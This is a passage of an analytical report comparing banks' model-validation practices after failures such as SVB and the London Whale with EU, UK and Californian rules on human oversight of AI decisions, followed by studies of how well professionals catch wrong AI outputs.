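SVB is a test of whether information and authority are enough, because its supervisors had both. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the same review, examiners rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 even though they repeatedly noted weak risk management. They rated its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) as strong over the same period. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* chapter describes internal surveillance reports from 2022 and early 2023 that highlighted rising interest rates, liquidity and the concentration of deposits in technology, all central to the failure.

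The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2022 examiners criticised how it modelled interest-rate risk and planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank collapsed before they finished. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* concluded that neither the bank's leaders nor its supervisors had fully appreciated how vulnerable it was. PBS highlighted another of the review's conclusions, that supervisors had been unwilling to be hard on management even when they saw problems growing.

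These two explanations point to different missing conditions. If supervisors did not understand the danger, they lacked competence, or at least attention. If they understood it but hesitated, the missing condition was incentives or influence. The review offers evidence for both, as the good ratings fit the first explanation better and the open findings fit the second. However, the Federal Reserve was examining its own conduct, and its reviewers knew in hindsight which of many possible risks had come true.

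### Do banks' models understate risk when it pays?

Two disasters are too few to show whether weak challenge is common, but the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold provide broader evidence. Under international rules, a bank weights each asset by risk, so a safe loan counts for less than a risky one, and holds capital in proportion to the weighted total. Large banks may estimate the weights with their own models if supervisors approve. A model that understates risk therefore lets a bank hold less capital, which shareholders usually prefer.

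The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, examined banks' internal models in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 findings, or about 25 per investigation. ECB (2021) estimated that around a third of the findings had a material effect, for example on the bank's required capital or its governance. The banks' risk-weighted assets for the investigated models rose by 12%, or about €275 billion, according to the ECB's press release. At an illustrative capital requirement of 10%, the banks would need €27.5 billion more capital. GlobalCapital's *ECB* reported an expected fall of 0.71 percentage points in the banks' main capital ratio.

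The inspectors found a surprising number of faults, given that these models had already passed supervisory approval and the banks had their own validators. But the validators may already have known about some of the faults, and the totals do not separate those they missed from those they reported but the banks did not fix. A supervisor may also demand higher risk weights out of caution, or because a bank broke a rule, without showing that the old estimates were wrong. The ECB let the banks keep using internal models, in some cases with conditions.

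*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to model-based capital rules in stages, to compare loans under the new rules with loans under the old ones. Banks systematically understated risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. A 2016 version of the study put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default, between 2.5% and 3% did.

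The evidence suggests that the banks' incentives, rather than a lack of knowledge, led them to underestimate risk. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reported that loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates than loans under the old rules, despite significantly lower risk weights. Banks moved to the new rules shortly before the financial crisis, when nearly everyone's forecasts were too low, but the crisis alone does not explain the difference because loans under the old rules went through it too. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, so they had apparently recognised the extra risk when setting the price but left it out when calculating capital.

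*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked at trading instead of lending. It counted violations, the days when a bank's loss exceeded its reported VaR, at US, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks calculate VaR for capital purposes at the 99% level, so an accurate model should produce two or three violations in a year of 250 trading days. When a bank's capital fell, violations were substantially more frequent the next quarter. The paper's first draft reported three times as many after a typical (one standard deviation) fall in capital, though the final figure may differ.

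A bank can lower its VaR without entering false numbers, since the rules leave it some choice of simulation method and of how much past data to include. Data from a calm period give a low estimate. Turbulent markets could still explain the results without deliberate underreporting, because they both reduce a bank's capital and produce losses that no model predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore used an international rule under which supervisors raise a bank's capital charge once it has had a certain number of violations. The benefit of understating risk changes abruptly at that point, while market conditions do not. They found that underreporting changed with the benefit, which supports a causal link.

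Neither study observed the validators, who may have missed the understatement, objected and been overruled, or never been asked to look for it. The studies do show that validators face pressure, and that it grows when a bank is short of capital, which is when an accurate number would be most useful. Most of the data come from before the 2011 guidance or from outside the United States, so the results provide little evidence about whether that guidance worked.

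### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve had trouble meeting its own standard, even though it has no shareholders to please. Each year it runs stress tests, which use models to estimate how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the tests in *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016). At the time, a poor result could stop a bank from paying dividends or buying back its shares. The GAO compared the Federal Reserve's procedures with federal control standards and the Federal Reserve's own guidance, and interviewed Federal Reserve staff and officials at 19 banking institutions.

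The Federal Reserve oversaw its individual models but had not managed their combined risk. GAO pointed out that it had not analysed how its modelling choices affected the overall result or how uncertain that result was, although its guidance to banks called both analyses important. Errors too small to matter in one model can add up, because a bank's final capital figure depends on many models. Without a range around that figure, neither the Federal Reserve nor the bank could tell whether a narrow failure fell within the models' margin of error.

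The Federal Reserve had the expertise, since it had written the guidance and employed many economists who could do the analysis. Its inspector general had also compared the validation of the stress-test models with that guidance, and the resulting report, *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), found room for improvement. But the outside challengers lacked the power to insist on changes. According to Orrick (2016), GAO made 15 recommendations, covering model risk, communication with banks and scenario design, and the Federal Reserve "generally agreed". More than three years later, GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations* (2020) reported that the agency had started some projects but had still not set up a process for communicating the uncertainty in its estimates or stated how much uncertainty it would tolerate.

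American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* quoted Mike Alix of the consulting firm PwC, who called the recommendations "tweaks" that fitted the direction the Federal Reserve was already taking. That may be a fair view of the tests' design, but it makes the delay harder to excuse, because an organisation that cannot finish small changes it agrees with is unlikely to respond faster to findings it dislikes.

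### How often does challenge work?

Failures leave much better records than successes. JPMorgan's emails became public because the bank lost $6 billion. If the Model Review Group had found the formula error in January 2012, the analyst would have corrected a spreadsheet, the traders might have had to reduce their positions, and probably nobody outside the bank would have heard of it. If a bank validates 1,000 models and three of them cause scandals, outsiders can study those three and still know nothing about the other 997. The public cases are therefore good evidence of how challenge fails, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

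There is little direct evidence that stronger validation makes models more accurate. A good test would compare forecasts with results at banks with stronger and weaker validators, or at the same bank before and after it strengthened its validators, but banks rarely publish the necessary data. The ECB's review may come closest. Its inspectors had no stake in the models, knew the subject and could impose binding deadlines, and their review led banks to change their models and capital figures. This shows that people who meet all three conditions can get a great deal corrected, but the rise in capital does not show whether the corrected models predicted losses better.

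Bisetti (2023) offers indirect evidence from the United States, where a policy change reduced the Federal Reserve's supervision of some banks but not others. In the banks with less supervision, the ratio of equity's market value to its book value fell by about 7% compared with similar banks. Changes in risk, financial reporting and expectations of a government bailout did not account for the difference. Shareholders therefore seem to have benefited from an outside check on management. But the study covers supervision as a whole, so it does not show whether examiners improved any of the banks' models.

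### Did the 2011 guidance just produce paperwork?

The London Whale gives some support to the banks' complaint that the guidance produced documents instead of better models. JPMorgan had a review group, a formal approval and a written plan for fixing the spreadsheets, but the model still went into use. SVB's supervisors also accumulated findings while the bank's main financial risk kept growing. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has argued that supervisors let process and documentation distract them from core financial risks.

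The complaint is a weaker argument for reducing challenge. JPMorgan's reviewers failed because they accepted a short back-test and did not enforce their own condition, and a shorter report would have had the same faults. SVB needed someone to demand evidence for one assumption, which would have taken a few pages. Investigators later learned from written records that the JPMorgan office had promised to automate the calculation. Such records also give a validator something to point to when a manager denies having heard of a problem.

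A fairer version of the complaint is that banks and examiners paid too much attention to the reports and too little to what changed because of them. The 2026 guidance dropped the test of whether challenge led to changes.

### Recurring patterns

The clearest pattern at JPMorgan is approval under a deadline, where the people who needed the model also controlled the timetable. A deadline gives even an honest reviewer a reason to approve a model with conditions before testing is finished, because refusing has immediate consequences and the missing test may have none. The temporary limit would have been safer if its expiry had forced the traders to cut their positions, rather than putting pressure on the reviewers to finish.

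Findings also stayed open for long periods at JPMorgan, at SVB and in the Federal Reserve's own stress tests. In each case someone had documented a weakness, so a lack of competence was not the main obstacle. The ECB attached deadlines and legal force to its findings, but the other challengers mostly depended on the goodwill of the people they had criticised.

A lack of senior challengers made these failures worse. A risk manager in JPMorgan's investment office had to question traders whose superiors ran the office, and SVB had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Giving the board a say in who becomes chief risk officer helps at the top but does little for a junior validator whose objection never reaches that level.

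The hardest failures for an outsider to notice are checks that exist only on paper. The New York examinations were in supervisory plans, JPMorgan's automation was in an approval document, and SVB had a consultant's study to support its assumption about deposits. Anyone who asked whether a check existed would have been told yes. An outsider would have learned more by asking whether anyone had carried out the check and what would have happened if the result had been unwelcome.

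## Do rules on human oversight of AI ask for the same things?

JPMorgan's reviewers were checking a model, and SVB's examiners were checking a whole bank. Most laws on human oversight of AI instead concern case-level review, in which a person looks at one decision about an applicant, a patient or a worker and can reject it. Bank supervisors wanted system-level challenge, which catches different errors, so a rule that secures one may do little for the other.

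### A loan that each kind of check could miss

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess 10,000 personal loan applications a year, and a loan officer has to confirm each result. In a successful system-level challenge before the launch, validators compare the system's predictions with three years of past loans and find that it underrates self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. The bank then limits the system to salaried applicants. Later, a nurse who earns €3,000 a month applies, and a clerk enters that figure as her yearly income. The system rejects her, as it should at that income. The loan officer has two minutes for the file and confirms the rejection without opening her payslip. The validators could hardly have prevented this, because the system is sound and one typing error in 10,000 files does not show up in their statistics.

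Now suppose the bank has careful loan officers but weak validators, and it uses the system for all applicants. The officers have time to read self-employed applicants' accounts, and in a year they correctly reverse 300 of the system's rejections. Case-level review has worked each time, but nobody counts the overrides, so the bank never learns that the system has a fault. When the bank later halves the time allowed for each application, wrong rejections start to reach customers.

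Some faults show up only when someone compares groups of applicants. Suppose the system rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants over 60 and 2% of younger ones. An officer reading the file of a rejected 63-year-old may judge whether that decision was fair, but cannot tell from the file that the system makes this error twice as often with older applicants. The override rule in the 2011 guidance connected the review of individual files with checks across many files.

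### What a reviewer needs

The best-developed account of case-level review is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set out four conditions for a person to do that reliably.

The person overseeing the system needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that might be a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it might be enough that the person can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. The person lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or if their workplace ignores their objections by default.

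Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Self-control means the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may anyone whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, means the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

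Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On this view, an organisation cannot fairly blame a reviewer it gave no real power or information. Like the Federal Reserve and OCC in 2011, they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

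The four conditions correspond only loosely to influence, competence and incentives. Causal power is closest to influence. A loan officer can reject an output with one click and still have no say in whether the bank keeps the system. That may be enough power for reviewing individual cases, but a validator has to persuade the head of lending.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. They reason that being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the four conditions already cover. Epistemic access also depends on circumstances. A senior credit analyst who sees only a score and two buttons is competent but has almost no access to the facts of the case. An inspector who checked only qualifications would miss this, so epistemic access is the better test for a reviewer.

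Incentives correspond to fitting intentions, but they lie outside the person. This makes them a more practical test, because an inspector can examine a bonus scheme but cannot observe intentions. The test is indirect, since some people do honest work under a bad bonus scheme, and others who have no stake in a verdict do not care about it. The four conditions do not include independence. The closest thing is a warning about role conflicts, such as that of a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also check the hiring system for unfairness.

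The bank standard has no equivalent of self-control. A validator with weeks to examine a model can recover from an inattentive afternoon, but a reviewer with several hundred files to clear may not notice that their attention has lapsed. The four conditions, in turn, include nothing like a record of changes. They describe what a person is able and willing to do, while the 2011 test also covered what had happened as a result.

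Sterz and colleagues note that people who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But they warn that if a reviewer has to file a report after every override, and cannot easily put the reason into words, the reviewer may let an output pass despite knowing it is wrong. This problem applies to the 2011 guidance, which asked banks to document overrides but did not ask officers to explain why they had agreed with the model, so agreeing was always less work.

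### Oversight in layers

One reviewer can rarely do everything, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that divides the job. Two of the twenty researchers who wrote it had also worked on the earlier paper. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. Its measure of effectiveness is the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

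The framework has at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs. In systemic oversight, they study results over days or weeks and redesign, retrain or restrict the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient (case-level review), a clinical safety officer watches for patterns in the errors, and a committee may limit the tool to certain groups of patients (system-level challenge).

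Gaube and colleagues also want information to pass between the layers, so that a radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake reports it to someone who can have the tool changed. The loan officers who made 300 overrides had nobody to report to. Adding overseers does not always help, though. When the group tried its framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, it found a risk that neither would act because they shared the responsibility.

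The paper breaks monitoring into three questions that help locate a failure: was the relevant information available, did the person notice it, and did they interpret it correctly? In the nurse's case, the payslip may not have been on the officer's screen, the officer may not have looked at it, or the officer may have seen the mismatch and assumed that the system had allowed for it. More training would not help if the payslip was never on the screen.

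A major advantage of judging oversight by harm is that checks that exist only on paper do not count. This approach also includes the harm that reviewers cause. The framework's most demanding goal is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the reviewer to leave correct outputs unchanged. A reviewer who rejected everything would prevent every wrong approval but make the service useless.

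Measuring how much harm overseers prevented is difficult because an organisation has to estimate what would have happened without them. A lender, for example, usually never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Serious harm may also be so rare that a year without it is little evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements is hard, and list evaluation among the open problems. A record of changes is a cruder measure, but an outsider can inspect it.

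### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The bank in the example would be a deployer, and perhaps also the provider if it had built the system itself.

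The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and to disregard, override or reverse an output or stop the system. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

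Competence is therefore an explicit requirement, as is influence, at least over individual outputs and the running of the system. Incentives are almost absent. Sterz and colleagues found little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law deals with actions, though they expected its heavy penalties to encourage compliance. But those penalties mainly target organisations, so a bank that fears a fine can still pay its loan officers by the number of files they close.

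The Act does not require independence either. A reviewer may work for the head of lending and earn a bonus on new loans. Under Article 14, the provider also chooses the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. This makes some sense, because the provider knows best how the system fails. But in bank terms, the developer is designing the check on its own model, and a provider that wants its product to look fast and reliable has little reason to design a demanding check.

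The closest thing to an exception is the rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two people are meant to reach their own conclusions, but both may work for a boss who wants a match.

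Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do. Sterz and colleagues call it a loose collection of items that range from very concrete to very vague. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or the many other reasons why people miss errors. It also covers the system's output but not its input, which they think can matter just as much. The nurse's case supports this, because an officer could interpret her rejection perfectly, as the correct result for someone who earns €3,000 a year, without noticing that the income figure was wrong.

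Article 26(5) is the most useful provision for system-level challenge. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think its use may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This gives the deployer a strong formal power as an organisation, but the Act does not specify who inside decides, or require that a reviewer's doubts reach that person. JPMorgan as an organisation also had the power to stop using its VaR model. Under the Act, banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law, so this part of oversight depends on bank supervision.

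Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. A log can help an investigator reconstruct a decision, but the Act does not require deployers to check whether their reviewers' overrides were right or whether anything changed because of them. Few bad loans default within six months, so a lender that deleted its logs after that time could not use them to check its overrides against defaults. Banks must keep the logs with their other records under financial law, which may preserve them for longer.

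### Can a regulator tell?

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator cannot observe this ability directly. It can see that the deployer assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers that poor evidence. He argues that a firm can credibly demonstrate the ability only by promising to pay if its oversight fails, which would also give it an incentive to keep its reviewers effective. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has some interest in the problem being difficult, but the experience of bank examiners supports him. According to guidance published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams preparing for Article 26(2) tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, although Ashdown and Millbrook had the same chart.

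The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

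The technical standards that would supply the detail are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply with the law. In a dispute, the courts will have to decide what "effectively overseen" means, and Sterz and colleagues offer their four conditions partly to help them.

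### When a human switches the protection off

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses human involvement differently. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Where consent or a contract allows the decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

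These protections cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. An organisation can therefore avoid the rule by adding a person to the process, and its customers can lose their rights as a result. This gives organisations a reason to claim that they have good overseers, whereas the AI Act requires them to have such overseers.

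Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without actually influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines cover the reviewer's competence and influence, but not whether the reviewer has a reason to agree with the computer.

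The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered in 2023 whether human involvement had been meaningful in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how qualified or knowledgeable the reviewers were. The two courts disagreed about much the same process, so "meaningful" evidently leaves judges a lot of discretion. The appeal court's approach is useful because it required Uber to prove that its reviewers were competent.

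The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The agency cannot then defend itself by pointing out that a bank employee makes the final decision. The test is how much the score determined the outcome, and a bank could investigate this by checking how often its staff depart from the score.

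The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package also called the Digital Omnibus. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In October, the Council announced an agreed position on the wider package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the existing article remains in force.

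### Britain and California

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits when they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision keep the right to be told about it, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits, but the Act sets no test of the reviewer's competence or authority. Ministers can define "meaningful human involvement" further in regulations.

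California's rules are more specific. Its privacy agency completed them in 2025, and businesses must follow them from January 2027. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to a technology if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. This test clearly requires competence and influence at case level, and it at least makes the reviewer look at something besides the output, which might have saved the nurse. For significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending, the rules give people notice and access to information. People can generally also opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result or another exception applies. Much of the data that banks hold is exempt because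 federal privacy law covers it, so the rules won't cover many loan decisions.

| Text | Independence | Competence | Influence | Record of changes | Rights of the person affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 guidance (US banks) | Yes, as support for incentives | Yes | Yes, over the model and its use | Yes, as evidence of influence | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, apart from double confirmation of biometric matches | Yes, with training | Yes, over outputs and the running of the system | No, only automatic logs | To be told about the system's use |
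| GDPR, Article 22 with the regulators' guidelines | No | Yes, in the guidelines | Yes, over the decision, in the guidelines | No | To obtain human intervention, respond and contest |
| UK Act of 2025 | No | Not specified | Not specified beyond "meaningful" involvement | No | To be told, respond, obtain human intervention and contest |
| California's rules | No | Yes, in interpreting and using the output | Yes, over the decision | No | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |

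None of the AI and data protection texts has a general requirement that reviewers be independent, or requires evidence that their objections changed anything. Competence and authority are easier to require by law because an organisation can provide them by choosing and training the right person, without changing who reports to whom or how it pays staff.

### Could oversight rules make things worse?

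Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks that such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that the available evidence suggests people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies make flawed and controversial systems look acceptable without correcting them. An agency can keep an unreliable system it might otherwise have had to abandon by pointing to the official who signs off each result, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official.

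Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show with empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. These justifications would then have to be open to public review and approved through a democratic process. Green calls this institutional oversight, in contrast to relying on individual human overseers.

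Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before agreeing on what makes it effective. They point to cases in which operators caught automated errors, and to research on designs that help. In one such design, the system offers a short list of answers that very likely contains the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses. For some tasks, people choosing from such a list made more accurate decisions.

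This is a reasonable defence of research into oversight, but it only partly answers Green, who can accept that some people catch some errors in some settings. Green is asking who has to show that oversight works, and when, and a legislator who requires it everywhere has assumed that it does. Gaube and colleagues, who also want to improve human oversight, concede much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

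The stronger objections to Green concern the alternative he proposes. Institutions also consist of people, and SVB's supervisors acted too late even though they had information, authority and a formal process. Keeping an algorithm out until its reviewers have been shown to work well also leaves the old procedure in place, which may mean a tired official deciding without an algorithm and making more errors. A fair test would compare the old procedure with the reviewed algorithm. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a private lender, although a lender's board or supervisor could demand the same evidence.

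Green's proposal has a good deal in common with effective challenge. Under both, someone asks whether an organisation should use a system at all, and the organisation needs evidence before it does. But the 2011 guidance called for banks to test the model in advance and to judge the validators by their qualifications, incentives and past results. Green wants the checkers themselves to be tested before anyone relies on them, and JPMorgan's Model Review Group never had to pass such a test.

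### More than the law asks, and less

A lender that applied effective challenge to its loan system would have to do several things that none of these laws clearly requires. People with no stake in the lending business would have to examine the system as a whole, and they would need enough authority to get it changed. The lender would also have to track what happened to the loans that officers approved against the system's advice. It would then probably discover the system's problem with self-employed applicants, which careful officers working under the AI Act could keep correcting in individual files indefinitely.

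In other respects the bank standard requires less. It has no equivalent of the stop button, because a credit model does nothing dangerous in the minute it might take someone to stop it. It also provides little guidance on keeping a reviewer attentive.

The largest omission from effective challenge is the person the decision affects. Bank supervisors wrote the 2011 guidance to protect banks from their models. Wrongly rejecting a customer costs the bank some interest, but wrongly approving one may cost it the whole loan, so a validator who thinks only of the bank's losses will worry more about approvals. The nurse is concerned about being wrongly rejected. Other US laws require lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons, but effective challenge itself gives her no right to learn that a model was involved, to correct her income or to ask for a human decision. The GDPR and the UK Act give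 people rights of this kind when a decision is solely automated. For high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

These rights also add a challenger whom the bank standard leaves out, the person affected by the decision. Nobody has a stronger incentive than the nurse to find the error in her file, and she knows her own salary better than any validator could. She lacks influence, but a right to contest the decision gives her some. She cannot judge the system as a whole, however. Contested decisions are also a one-sided sample of the errors, because customers who receive loans they cannot afford are unlikely to complain in time. If the nurse contests her decision, the bank will correct one figure, but it will learn that its clerks often confuse monthly and yearly income only if someone compares her complaint with the others.

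## How well do people catch and correct wrong AI outputs?

The AI Act and California's rules both rely on a competent person with authority over an output to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do, often by planting errors in an AI system's advice and counting how many the professionals reading it miss. In many of these experiments, the catch rate, or the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, was low even though participants were free to reject any of the advice.

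### Doctors with faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

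That figure probably understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because it averages over all six cases, including three without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors the AI made on its own. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones, but also 23 right answers to wrong ones.

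When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 instances (65%). Physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 instances when they thought none of the cited sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible. Still, a hospital could not rely on citations to protect it from wrong answers.

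Experienced people catch more wrong AI outputs, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

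Physicians also miss errors in text they could easily edit. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Review can work much better on other kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in their sentence, which probably made them easier to spot than a fluent but wrong reply. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to remember what was left out.

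Data from working hospitals are more reassuring but harder to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. They evidently did not accept drafts automatically, but it is unclear whether they rejected the faulty ones or just preferred to write their own. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot. This is little evidence of how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

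### Recruiters and loan officers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

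About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw those of a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Despite this warning, the professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce the bias over nationality.

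The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. However, the professionals did not override the discriminatory system more often than the other one.

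Their pay may be part of the reason. It depended on the performance of the people they chose, and the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one on the researchers' training data (about 92%, compared with 85%). Nobody lost money by discriminating, and a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayments is in a similar position.

### AI-written code

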